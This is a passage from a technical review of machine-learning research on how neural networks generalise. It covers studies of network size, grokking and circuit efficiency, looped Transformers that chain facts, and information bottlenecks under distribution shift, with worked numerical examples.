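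*Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful evidence on when extra size does harm. The researchers trained language models on facts of the form "A is B's father" and tested them on facts that were missing from the training data but followed from it by hidden rules, such as who is whose grandfather. After long training, a medium-sized model had the lowest test loss. But at their best points during training, the larger models could match it. They had learned to infer the missing facts and then overfitted.

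The best network size grew with the number and complexity of the facts. At that size, a model handled about 0.008 bits of reasoning-related information per parameter, compared with the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues found for plain storage. The two figures measure different kinds of information, but they suggest that inferring a fact takes far more parameters than storing one. Wang and colleagues chose the point in training where each model had its lowest loss on the test questions, so a developer would need similar questions to know when to stop training.

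### What would reconcile the results

Barron and White's larger networks failed on unseen pairs of familiar digits, while Huang and colleagues' larger models did well on unseen pairs of familiar symbols. One likely reason is the amount of data. Barron and White's 10.63-million-parameter network could store about 38 million bits and was trained thousands of times on the same 196 problems, worth about 830 bits. Huang and colleagues had 5,000 training pairs for each task, which leaves far fewer rules that fit the examples by accident, and their models were also trained on billions of tokens of other text. Redhardt and colleagues never ran out of new inputs. A small network may therefore have an advantage mainly when the data are few and repeated. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that stopping a larger network's training early could provide some of the same benefit.

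The mix of tasks also matters. The 1,460-parameter network succeeded when one rule accounted for all of its training data and failed once the capital cities were added. Huang and colleagues' account would predict this, because a small network has no spare capacity to learn a rule when it must also learn other material. The model of Farné and colleagues explains why a larger network can learn both.

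The evidence for small networks comes from filling gaps inside the range of the training data, and the small network did badly on the one test with larger numbers. The evidence for large networks comes from new examples of the same kind or from new combinations that the training data covered well. None of these experiments compares network sizes on longer inputs or on data where a shortcut has stopped working.

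One experiment could address all three differences. It would train networks with between a thousand and ten million parameters on addition. The number of addition problems would range from a few hundred to more than the largest network can store, and the number of unrelated facts in the training data would also vary. Each combination would need several random seeds and a stopping point chosen without the test answers. The researchers would score every network on withheld pairs of digits and on longer numbers. If limited storage produces general rules, the smaller networks should do better on the longer numbers too, and the size at which their advantage disappears should increase with the amount of data. If Huang and colleagues are right, adding facts should remove the advantage of the smallest networks first.

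## Grokking and training with high learning rates

Some of the larger networks in the experiments on size did best when training stopped early. In grokking, by contrast, a network starts to generalise only long after it has memorised its training examples. The network keeps its full capacity throughout, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the shift from memorising to generalising.

### The original experiment

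In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small Transformer on tables of arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round after 96. Their best-known run used division. In this arithmetic, 5 divided by 2 is 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which wraps round to 5. Leaving out division by 0, the table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. The network trained on a random half of them and had to fill in the rest. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 51 comes after 50.

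The network got nearly all its training entries right in under 1,000 steps. On the held-out entries it improved very little before 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to reach the same accuracy. It had about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that represent the symbols. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, it could store about 1.4 million bits, almost 50 times the roughly 31,000 needed to list the 4,656 training answers. Even with room to memorise the list, it ended with a solution that filled in the whole table.

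The delay before the network generalised depended on the amount of data. In another of Power and colleagues' tables, each entry combines two of the 120 ways of reordering five objects. When the network trained on 25% to 30% of that table, cutting the training data by 1% lengthened the typical time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With plenty of data, training and held-out accuracy rose at almost the same time. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most of the other settings they tried. The network generalised only when the learning rate was within a tenfold range. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, it never generalised in the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

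The held-out entries are a random sample of the same table, so this experiment tests generalisation to new examples of the same kind, not out-of-distribution generalisation.

### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the late switch as a competition between two circuits, which are mechanisms in the network that turn inputs into answers. One circuit memorises the training examples and the other applies the rule. A network can contain both, and it adds their outputs together.

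The network gives every possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Once it gets all its training examples right, it can still lower the cross-entropy loss by raising the scores of the right answers. Higher scores usually take larger weights, however, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. If the circuit that computes the rule is more efficient than the one that memorises answers, training can lower the total of loss and penalty by strengthening the first and weakening the second. As this happens, accuracy on unseen examples rises.

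Test accuracy rises late only if the network also learns the rule more slowly than it memorises. Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation that replaced the circuits with two fixed tables of answers, one for the general rule and one for memorisation, each with an adjustable strength. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, the test loss fell late in training. When it was less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables were equally quick to learn, the test loss fell without delay.

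The rule gains its advantage as the training set grows. A memorising circuit has to change with almost every added example, so it needs larger weights to keep its scores at the same level. A circuit for the rule already gives the right answer to the new example, so it doesn't have to change. Suppose, with invented figures, that a given level of confidence takes squared weights totalling 600 for the rule and 0.5 per example for memorising. Training favours memorising at 500 examples, where it needs only 250, and the rule at 5,000 examples, where memorising needs 2,500. The totals are equal at 1,200 examples, which is the critical dataset size.

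Under MDL, the rule for addition replaced the table of single-digit sums at a similar crossover, with the two compared by bits rather than squared weights. But Marty and colleagues' models fit the data to different degrees, so a stronger penalty could change which one the learner picked. Here both circuits fit the training data perfectly, so the choice depends only on which has the smaller sum of squared weights. The theory therefore predicts that stronger weight decay will not change the critical dataset size.

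### Testing the critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on one-layer Transformers that learned addition modulo 113, a table of 12,769 sums. To measure memorising alone, they trained networks on random answers. To measure the rule alone, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the output came from a trigonometric method of addition that earlier researchers had found in such networks. The size of the weights needed for a given score grew with the dataset in the memorising networks and stayed level in the networks that had learned the rule. Results for both kinds varied considerably between random seeds.

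They also predicted that grokking should be reversible. To test this, they took a network that had learned the full table and continued training it on a small part of that table, which it already got entirely right. When that part was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero. The fall was sharp and came at almost the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. The same happened on other arithmetic tasks.

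When the training set is close to the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end with a mixture of them. The researchers trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with middling test accuracy, 83% in one case. This is weaker support for the theory, because it allows such mixtures but doesn't require them.

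The successful predictions make circuit efficiency a convincing account of grokking with weight decay, but Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They suggest that gradient descent itself also tends towards efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does, which would also explain why grokking takes longer without weight decay.

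The delay is weak evidence about the quality of the final solution. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, also explain grokking by the size of the weights. They used this explanation to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression, and induced it in arithmetic tasks by adding irrelevant inputs.

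### Chaining and comparing facts

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a grokked solution also works out of distribution, and found that it did on one task but not on the other.

In the first task, the network had to chain two facts without writing down any steps in between. For example, from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", it had to work out when Barack's wife was born. The dataset had 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities. The training data contained every fact on its own, plus 273,600 two-step chains built from 38,000 of the facts. One test used new chains of those 38,000 facts, and the OOD test used chains of the other 2,000, which had never appeared in a chain during training.

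An eight-layer Transformer fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. By then, its accuracy had not passed 9.2% on new chains of facts that had appeared in other chains during training. After about 50 times as many steps, it got almost all of these new chains right. On chains of facts that had never appeared in a chain during training, it still scored zero after 2 million steps. Larger networks and larger datasets did not change this.

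The speed of grokking depended on the ratio of chains to single facts. At 18 chains per fact, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new chains before it had finished fitting the training data. When Wang and colleagues kept the ratio fixed and added entities, the delay relative to fitting the training data stayed about the same. They conclude that the distribution of the data matters, not its size. This is consistent with a critical dataset size, because the same reasoning about efficiency explains both. A memorising network has to store all the facts and all the chains, which came to 313,600 items in this experiment. A network that works out the chains needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Adding entities increases both numbers in proportion, while adding chains increases only the number of items a memorising network has to store.

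The need for two copies explains the OOD failure. Wang and colleagues traced the network's internal values and found that the lower layers look up Barack's wife and the upper layers then look up Michelle's year of birth. Information moves only upwards through the layers, so the upper layers cannot use facts stored in the lower ones and need their own copies. During training, the network builds these copies only for facts that come second in some training chain. It doesn't build them for unchained facts, because they would take up weights without reducing the training loss. The pressure towards efficiency that removes memorised chains therefore does not favour storing the copies that the OOD test requires.

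The second task was to compare two entities, for instance by saying which of two people is younger. The network again learned some facts only on their own and generalised late, but this time it also succeeded on facts that had never appeared in a comparison. It looks up both ages in parallel in the lower layers and compares them in the upper layers. It needs only one copy of each fact and stores all the facts in the same place, whether or not training used them in comparisons.

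In a harder version, the researchers withheld all the attribute values of some entities and gave the network only some comparisons between those entities and familiar ones. After long training, the network compared the new entities with each other at 99.3% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing. It had inferred most of the missing values. Grokking can therefore produce a solution that still works when the data distribution shifts, if the most efficient solution to the training data happens to have the right form.

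### Reusing the same layers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, narrowed down the failure on chains by mixing chained and unchained facts. An ordinary Transformer eventually made progress when the unchained fact came first and the chained one second. It stayed near chance whenever the unchained fact came second, as we would expect from the missing copies.

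They then made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that information passes through the same four layers twice. A fact stored in those layers is therefore available at both steps. The table shows the accuracy of these looped networks on invented facts and on facts from the Wikidata database written in ordinary language, for two Transformer designs.

| Position of unchained facts | GPT design, invented | Llama design, invented | GPT design, Wikidata | Llama design, Wikidata |
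|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| first only | 97% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| second only | 97% | 83% | 79% | 74% |
| both | 84% | 54% | 66% | 62% |

Sharing weights constrains a network by leaving it half as many separate layers to store things in. But *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) shows that this smaller capacity is not why sharing works. It compared four-layer networks that had the same number of weights but ran through their layers one, two, four or eight times. The network that ran through them once never solved chains of facts that had not been chained in training. With two loops, the network learned to do so after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and with four loops after about 2,000. The looped networks first memorised the training data, then solved new chains of facts that had been chained in training,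 and only then solved chains of facts that had not.

Kohli and colleagues also tested longer chains, using a separate set of facts. They trained a network that looped through its layers eight times on chains of up to 12 facts. When they ran it for more loops than in training, it could handle chains of up to 19. Without the extra loops, their networks struggled with anything longer than the training chains, and with too many loops their answers got worse again. This is OOD generalisation to longer inputs, but it depends on using a suitable number of loops.

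*DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that a plain looped Transformer fitted all its training data after 3,000 passes but still chained facts imperfectly, especially outside the training distribution.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks whether such long training is needed. Their looped network took about a million steps to grok chains of the 2,000 unchained facts. When they added training chains that used each of these facts in both positions, the network solved the test chains within 300,000 steps. It used the same internal method, finding Michelle first and then her year of birth, so the longer training had made up for missing data. When they added chains with those facts only in second position, the learning curve looked like grokking, but the network no longer found its answers through the intermediate entity.

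He and colleagues then taught the grokked network 2,000 new facts. The network could immediately use a new fact as the first step of a chain. When the new fact came second, the network found the right intermediate entity but failed to complete the chain. If it had learned a general rule for chaining facts, the position would not have mattered. It needed either another round of grokking or many more examples with the new facts.

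### When memorisation comes second

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, September 2026) measures generalisation and memorisation in bits. It reports that the models generalised first and memorised later, the reverse of the order that grokking suggests.

The experiment used an invented language with 60 words in six categories of 10. Every sentence has a core of five words, one from each of five categories in a fixed order, plus a word from the sixth category at the beginning or end. There are 100,000 possible cores, and the training data used half of them. A network that has learned nothing about the language needs 6 × log₂ 60, or about 35.4, bits to encode a sentence. One that has learned the grammar perfectly needs about 20.9 bits, made up of one bit for the position of the extra word and log₂ 10 for each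 of the six words. If a network encodes its training sentences in fewer than 20.9 bits, it must have memorised something about which cores were in the training data.

Three Transformers of different sizes all began by generalising. Their losses on training sentences and on sentences with unseen cores fell together towards 20.9 bits. The smallest network stayed near that level for the rest of its million training steps. In the medium-sized network, the two losses gradually diverged. The largest network partly lost the grammar it had learned, as its loss fell further on training sentences but became much higher on sentences with unseen cores.

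It lost the grammar for a very small gain. The training data contained exactly half the cores, so knowing exactly which half would save only one bit per sentence. Recording that half takes about 100,000 bits. By the 3.6-bit figure, the three networks can hold roughly 7,000, 106,000 and 750,000 bits, so only the smallest, which kept generalising, was clearly too small to memorise the cores.

However, scarce capacity does not explain why generalisation came first. In a second language, the training set had only 8,000 short sentences, and the largest network had almost ten times the capacity needed to memorise them. It still learned which category follows which within 300 steps, less than three passes through the data, and lost part of this knowledge much later.

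These results fit the theory of circuit efficiency better than they first appear to. Grokking requires a rule that is slow to learn, but networks learn the order of word categories quickly. The researchers also used no weight decay, so nothing penalised the growth of memorising circuits once the network had learned the grammar. The unseen sentences were new combinations of familiar words, drawn at random from the same language, so the study does not show how well the network would handle data less like the training set at either stage of training. It does show that longer training can destroy a general solution as well as produce one.

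### Branwen's proposal

If a memorising solution is stable, waiting for the network to leave it may take too long. The essayist Gwern Branwen (2024) writes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that grokking everything would be impossibly expensive for a large language model. He proposes forcing the network out of the memorising solution by raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

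In this argument, the loss is a landscape with a height for every setting of the weights, and training moves downhill into a nearby valley. Branwen thinks that for current networks this valley usually holds a mixture of memorised examples and shortcuts. That mixture needs precise weights, so its valley is narrow, while a simple general algorithm works with many settings of the weights and so has a wide valley. A high learning rate means large steps, which carry the network out of a narrow valley but not out of a wide one. Branwen would therefore raise and lower the learning rate in cycles, using high rates to move the network out of one solution and low rates to let it settle into the next.

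He combines this with a network of more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, and a small training set of about 100 million words. He thinks a very large network has smooth paths between distant solutions that training can follow, whereas training would get stuck in a smaller one. The text should be as varied as possible and free of duplicates, so that memorising it brings little benefit. He expects such a network to forget most of what it reads, much as people remember few exact sentences but generalise well, and to do badly on ordinary tests until late in training.

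Branwen writes that "too-extensive memorization is the enemy of abstraction", and Barron and White would agree. They prevent memorisation by using a network of 1,460 parameters. Branwen's network could store its training text thousands of times over, so he relies on the training procedure to make memorised details unstable. He rates his proposal "unlikely".

Branwen suggests a test using arithmetic. Researchers would set aside the hardest problems, perhaps the 0.1% that an existing model finds most difficult, or problems with more digits than those in training. They would then train networks at several scales with and without the cyclical schedule and compare how fast errors on the hard problems fall as scale increases. Comparing error rates at only the current scale could mislead. For example, suppose errors start at 20% under ordinary training and fall by a tenth with every doubling of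 scale, while under the cyclical schedule they start at 40% and fall by three tenths. The cyclical schedule would still produce more errors after two doublings, but fewer after the third. If the cyclical schedule did better, researchers could look inside the network for a real algorithm for addition. Branwen also suggests training small image classifiers this way and testing them on sketches, damaged photographs and pictures altered to fool them.

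The evidence so far covers only parts of the proposal. Branwen points to Kim and colleagues' *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) and to a project called NanoGPT Slowrun, which get more out of limited text with larger or combined networks, heavy regularisation and many passes through the data. These results support large networks and strong regularisation, but they do not test high cyclical learning rates. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) supports high rates more directly, though its networks are far smaller than those Branwen has in mind. However, Power and colleagues found that too high a learning rate prevented generalisation on their arithmetic tables.

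In the experiments on chained facts, an ordinary Transformer left its memorising solution for a more efficient one, but the new solution still failed on every chain of facts that had not been chained in training. A schedule that drives a network towards wide valleys will help only if the widest valley contains the rule that holds after the shift. For chains of facts, a change to the network's design made that rule easier to reach.

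## Bottlenecks inside the network

Looped networks chained unfamiliar facts better than ordinary Transformers because information takes a different route through their layers. A bottleneck also affects how information moves through a network, by limiting how much, or what kind, gets past a certain point. The number of weights can stay the same, so a network with a billion weights may still have to base its answer on a ten-bit summary of each picture. Advocates hope that such a short summary will have to be an abstraction.

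### Counting the bits that pass

Let X be the input and Z the code, meaning the values that come out of the bottleneck. The mutual information between them is

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

H(X), the entropy of X, is the average number of bits needed to write down an input X. H(X|Z) is the average number still needed once the code Z is known. The difference is the amount of information the code contains about the input, which is zero if the two are independent.

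Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 1999. It selects the code that minimises

I(X;Z) − β × I(Z;Y)

where Y is the right answer. Each bit that the code keeps about the input raises the total by 1, and each bit that it provides about the answer lowers the total by β. MDL also counts bits, but it counts the bits needed to describe the model, whereas the bottleneck counts the bits that the model passes on about each input.

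Suppose the input is ten coin tosses, written as ten bits, and the answer is the first bit. Here are four possible codes.

| Code | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Total | Total if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all ten bits | 10 | 1 | 10 − β | 7 |
| the first bit | 1 | 1 | 1 − β | −2 |
| the second bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| always the same value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 3, the first bit gives the lowest total, but with β below 1, the best code is constant and the network learns nothing. If we limit the code to one bit, the network can't copy the input, and only the first bit (or its opposite) allows perfect answers. This code is an abstraction by Millidge's definition, since it is the smallest summary that answers the question. But if the second bit had always matched the first in training, a one-bit code might have kept that shortcut instead, which could give wrong answers after a shift.

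Mutual information also doesn't measure how complicated the code is to compute, as Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) acknowledge in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. Suppose a coin toss decided the answer for each of the 1,024 possible inputs. A network could memorise all 1,024 answers, look up the one it needs and send it through the bottleneck as a single bit. I(X;Z) would be about 1, the same as for the simple rule. A bottleneck therefore limits how much information the network passes on about each input, but the layers before it can still memorise the training examples.

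### Training with a noisy code

For photographs, computing mutual information exactly would require the probability of every possible picture. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced it with an upper limit that gradient descent can reduce. The first part of their network, the encoder, turns each input into a centre μ and a spread σ for every number in the code. The code itself is random:

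z = μ + σ × ε

Here ε is a fresh draw from a standard bell curve, which has centre 0 and spread 1. The rest of the network, the decoder, receives only z. The loss on one example is

−ln(probability the decoder gives the right answer) + β × penalty

and for each number in the code

penalty = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

In this version β multiplies the compression term, so a larger β means more compression, the reverse of the earlier formula. The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, which makes z pure noise. To pass on any information about the input, the encoder has to move the centres (μ) apart or reduce the noise (σ), and both raise the penalty.

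In the ten-bit example, the encoder could set μ to 1 when the first bit is 1 and to −1 when it is 0, with σ = 0.5. The penalty is then 0.82, or 1.18 bits after dividing by ln 2. A decoder that looks only at the sign of z makes mistakes 2.3% of the time. Halving σ raises the penalty to 2.05 bits and cuts the mistakes to about 3 in 100,000. Encoding the second bit in the same way, with σ = 0.5, would add 1.18 bits to the penalty without improving any answers, so training removes that bit from the encoding.

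Alemi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a code of 256 numbers. The error on new digits of the same kind as the training set was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network and 1.34% with dropout. Identifying a digit takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, and the error rose sharply when the penalty was strong enough to push the code below that. But the best results came when the code carried more than this minimum, somewhere between 10 and 100 bits.

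The networks with a bottleneck were also much harder to fool with altered pictures. Alemi and colleagues attribute this to the noise, since a tiny change to the picture has to shift the code by more than its random spread to have much effect. Chang and colleagues found that networks became easier to fool when they strengthened the simplicity bias with smoother activation functions.

### The dispute over compression during training

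In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested that ordinary networks might form such codes without any penalty. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested this on small networks with seven hidden layers, narrowing from 12 units to 2. Each network had to sort the 4,096 possible 12-bit patterns into two classes. With so few patterns, they could run all of them through the network. They divided each unit's output range into 30 equal bins, recorded which bin each output fell into, and calculated the mutual information from the results. They repeated this for 50 sets of starting weights.

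Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby observed two phases of training. In a short fitting phase, the layers gained information about the answer. In the second, which took up most of the training, the layers lost information about the input. The researchers attributed this loss to the randomness of training on small batches. Once the training error is low, the differences between batches outweigh the average gradient, so the weights drift at random among settings that fit the data, and details of the input disappear. They believed this compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep networks. If so, ordinary training would already apply the constraint that others were trying to add.

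In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) reproduced the two phases and then changed the activation function. The original networks used tanh, a curve that flattens at −1 and 1. With ReLU, which has no upper limit, the information about the input kept rising and the compression phase disappeared. The same difference appeared in larger networks trained on MNIST.

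They explained it with a single tanh unit. When its weight is small, different inputs produce different outputs near the middle of the tanh curve. As the weight grows, the outputs spread across more of the 30 bins. Filling all the bins evenly would give log₂ 30, or about 4.9, bits of information. When the weight becomes very large, almost every output is close to −1 or 1, so only two bins are in use and the measured information falls to about 1 bit. A ReLU unit's outputs keep spreading out as the weight grows.

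The bins were part of the measurement, not the network. Without them, the network's exact outputs would generally identify the input completely, and for continuous inputs the mutual information would be infinite. The measured compression therefore depended on how the researchers rounded the outputs. Even two networks that compute the same function can get different values if their internal numbers differ in scale.

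Saxe and colleagues also found every combination of compression and generalisation. Some tanh networks compressed and generalised well, while others, trained on 30% of the patterns, compressed but still overfitted. Some networks that did not compress generalised, and others overfitted badly. Training on all the examples at every step, which removes the randomness, made little difference to the compression, and this counts against the proposal that randomness causes it.

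One of their results supports a weaker version of the theory. They gave a network 30 useful inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. Its information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, but its total information about the input didn't fall. The drop happened while the network was learning to use the useful inputs, not in a separate phase. So a network can learn to ignore irrelevant inputs without compressing its input overall.

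Later studies found compression in more cases. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Gabrié and colleagues, who observed it in ReLU networks on tasks with relevant and irrelevant information. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) redefines the bottleneck using synergy, the predictive information that inputs provide only in combination, and reports clear compression phases where the standard measure shows none. These findings weaken the claim that compression occurs only with tanh, but Saxe and colleagues' counterexamples to the claim that compression is what makes networks generalise still stand.

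### What a compressed code guarantees

Even if networks don't compress by themselves, adding a bottleneck might help them generalise. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, began with a conjecture from 2019 about the generalisation gap, which is a network's expected loss on the training distribution minus its loss on the training examples. According to the conjecture, with probability at least 1 − δ,

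gap ≤ √((2^I(X;Z) + log(2/δ)) / 2n)

for n training examples. A network that memorises its answers breaks this rule. Take inputs of 20 bits, of which there are about a million, and let coin tosses decide the answers. A network memorises 500 of them and sends the stored answer through a one-bit bottleneck. With δ = 0.05, the formula puts the gap below 10 percentage points. The true gap is about 50 points, because the network gets all of its training examples right and only half of the rest. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues had found a counterexample with the same weakness in 2020. The formula holds only if the encoder is fixed before anyone draws the training data.

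Kawaguchi and colleagues proved a limit that also covers encoders trained on the data. It grows roughly in proportion to

√((I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S)) / n)

The first term, I(X;Z|Y), is the information the code keeps about the input beyond what the answer provides. In the ten-bit example, it is 0 bits when the code is the first bit and 9 bits when the code is a full copy. The second term is the information the encoder φ holds about the training set S, which must also be small for a compressed code to help. A network that has memorised 500 random answers holds at least 500 bits, so the second term divided by n is at least 1, and the formula correctly gives no guarantee.

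They trained 540 image networks on CIFAR-10 with no bottleneck penalty. Compression of the code predicted the gap fairly well on its own, but better in combination with the second term. The correlation with the gap in loss was 0.72 for the mutual information of the most compressed layer and 0.85 for the combined measure. The advantage was much smaller when the researchers compared only rankings. The average mutual information across layers then reached 0.85 by itself, against 0.86 for the combined measure.

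A smaller experiment, with 216 networks that sorted points on a plane into five groups, gave correlations of 0.37 and 0.41. These low correlations are hard to interpret because the experiment was designed to keep I(X;Z) almost constant, which limited how much I(X;Z) could predict. Both the theory and the tests concern new examples from the training distribution.

Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (June 2026), examined a different assumption, that a code with little information about its input must also be well organised. By this they mean that the codes for each class form a tight cluster far from the others. This is close to what we usually want from an abstraction, since the network then treats all cats, for example, nearly alike.

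Either property can occur without the other. If the codes for different cats are almost identical but the noise is even smaller than the differences between them, the clusters are tight and the code still identifies each cat. With large noise, the code carries little information about any picture, but the clusters are loose and may overlap.

Adilova and colleagues trained about 500 networks of eight designs on five datasets of images and text. Among the networks with a bottleneck penalty, those that kept more information about the input tended to have tighter clusters. The rank correlation between mutual information and cluster looseness was −0.75 on the training data. In networks with random noise but no bottleneck penalty, it was −0.46. Changing the training settings could reverse the correlation, which was −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37 in three groups of runs. The researchers suspect that how well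 a network generalises affects both its mutual information and its clustering.

The strongest bottleneck penalties left networks unable to fit their training data, which led to low mutual information, scattered codes and low accuracy together. This explains part of the pattern seen with the penalty. It also means that a developer cannot conclude from a fall in mutual information that the network has found a better abstraction.

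### Bottlenecks and changing environments

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) ask when a bottleneck helps after a shift. They assume that the training data come from several environments, such as different farms, and that the developer knows which environment each example came from. An older method, invariant risk minimisation, looks for a code for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. A feature whose relation to the answer varies between environments should fail this test.

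The test can miss shortcuts when the real feature settles the answer completely. Suppose that a network distinguishes cows from camels using two numbers. Shape is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Background is 1 for grass and −1 for sand, and it usually matches the animal. The network answers "cow" when

3 × shape + 2 × background

is above zero. It never makes a mistake in training: even a cow on sand gets 3 − 2 = 1. As it is already perfect in every environment, the invariance test has no objection to it. But if a new desert has a background value of −2, a cow there gets 3 − 4 = −1, and the network calls it a camel.

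A bottleneck can remove the background in this case. If the background matches the animal 90% of the time, recording both shape and background takes about 1.47 bits per picture, while shape alone takes 1 bit. Background alone also takes 1 bit but leads to mistakes. The smallest code that allows perfect answers therefore contains only the shape.

The bottleneck fails by itself when the shortcut predicts the label better than the real feature does. For example, because of labelling errors, an object's shape might match the label in 75% of pictures in every environment, while its colour matches the label in 90% of pictures in one environment and 80% in another. Shape and colour each take one bit to encode, so the bottleneck keeps colour, the better predictor. The invariance test works here because only shape has the same relation to the label in both environments.

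Ahuja and colleagues proved that combining the two constraints succeeds in both situations, whereas each constraint alone succeeds in only one. The proof relies on demanding conditions. The features must mix linearly, and when the answers are noisy, there must be more than twice as many environments as numbers in the input. The classification result also requires the real features to stay within the range the training data covered. If they can leave that range, no method can guarantee success in the cases the researchers studied. The theory therefore applies to changes in background but does not support claims about longer or larger inputs.

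In practice they trained on

loss + λ × (invariance penalty) + γ × (variance of the code)

The last term replaces the entropy of the code, which is difficult to compute. A bell curve has the highest possible entropy for a given variance, so reducing the variance lowers the maximum entropy the code can have. But it doesn't always remove information. A network could halve every value in a hidden layer, which cuts the variance to a quarter, and double the weights applied to that layer, without losing anything. The experiments therefore test the effect of keeping internal values small and close together, and only loosely test mutual information.

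The table gives accuracy on data from new environments. "Exact labels" means that a digit's shape determined its class, and "noisy labels" means that some labels were wrong.

| Test | Ordinary training | Bottleneck only | Invariance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, exact labels | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Coloured digits, noisy labels | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
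| Wildlife photographs (Terra Incognita) | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| Objects on misleading backgrounds (COCO) | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The results on the coloured digits match the theory's prediction. With noisy labels, the bottleneck tripled the accuracy to 50.2%, which is no better than guessing between the two classes. The bottleneck stopped the network from following a colour that had become misleading, but did not get it to use the shape. On the two sets of photographs, the bottleneck alone gave the highest accuracy, 6.6 and 9 percentage points higher than ordinary training. These gains are some of the better evidence that constraining the code can help under a real shift.

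The combination was less dependable than the theory suggests. On an artificial version of the cow and camel problem with three environments, ordinary training had an error of 42%, and both the bottleneck and the combination reduced it to zero. With six environments, the bottleneck had an error of 2%, but the combination had an error of 43%. Ahuja and colleagues think the combination would do better on the COCO pictures if it were tuned to give more weight to the bottleneck. A developer would need to know which kind of shift to expect before choosing the weighting.

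A bottleneck can also speed up learning. In the cow and camel example, ordinary gradient descent eventually stops relying on the background, but very slowly. Ahuja and colleagues calculated a case in which, after the same training time, the background's weight was at most 0.1% of the shape's weight with the bottleneck penalty and at least 9% without it.

### Predicting unfamiliar systems

Rajpal and Goodman (July 2026) make the strongest claim for a bottleneck. In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, they conclude that one is necessary for out-of-distribution generalisation on their time-series task. A network had to predict the next step of one of several moving systems, each described by three values that change according to fixed equations. The best known is the Lorenz system, a simplified model of air currents in which the system's path never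 settles into a repeating loop.

The researchers trained the network on three systems (Lorenz, Rössler and Sprott B) and tested it on three others (Chen, Sprott A and Lissajous). At each step, the network received the three values spread over ten numbers by a random rotation, with added noise. Training used many rotations, so the network could not rely on any one number always meaning the same thing.

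The ten numbers entered a recurrent layer of 500 units with fixed random weights. A trainable layer, the bottleneck, combined the 500 outputs into a much shorter list, and a linear readout used that list to predict the next ten numbers. Gradient descent trained the bottleneck's weights over 100 rounds, and a standard regression method set the readout's weights.

Without the bottleneck, the network fitted its training data but failed on new rotations of the familiar systems and on the three new systems. Adding the bottleneck made it do well on both. Its loss was then typically about the same on the new systems as on the new rotations, so changing the equations added little difficulty. Testing on new systems is a shift to new sources, and in this respect the test is harder than most in the literature on bottlenecks.

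The effect of the bottleneck's width is harder to reconcile with the researchers' explanation. Three numbers would be enough to describe each system, yet the prediction loss kept falling as the bottleneck widened to ten numbers, the width of the input, and rose only slightly beyond that. Rajpal and Goodman point out that the values in the bottleneck still varied mainly along three directions, so the network learned the three-dimensional description even when it had room for more.

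Removing the bottleneck also appears to remove the only layer that gradient descent trains. If so, the comparison changes both the network's narrowest width and whether it has a trained layer. Widening the bottleneck hurts performance only slightly, which suggests that having a trained layer may matter more. A control with a trained layer of 500 units would help separate the two effects.

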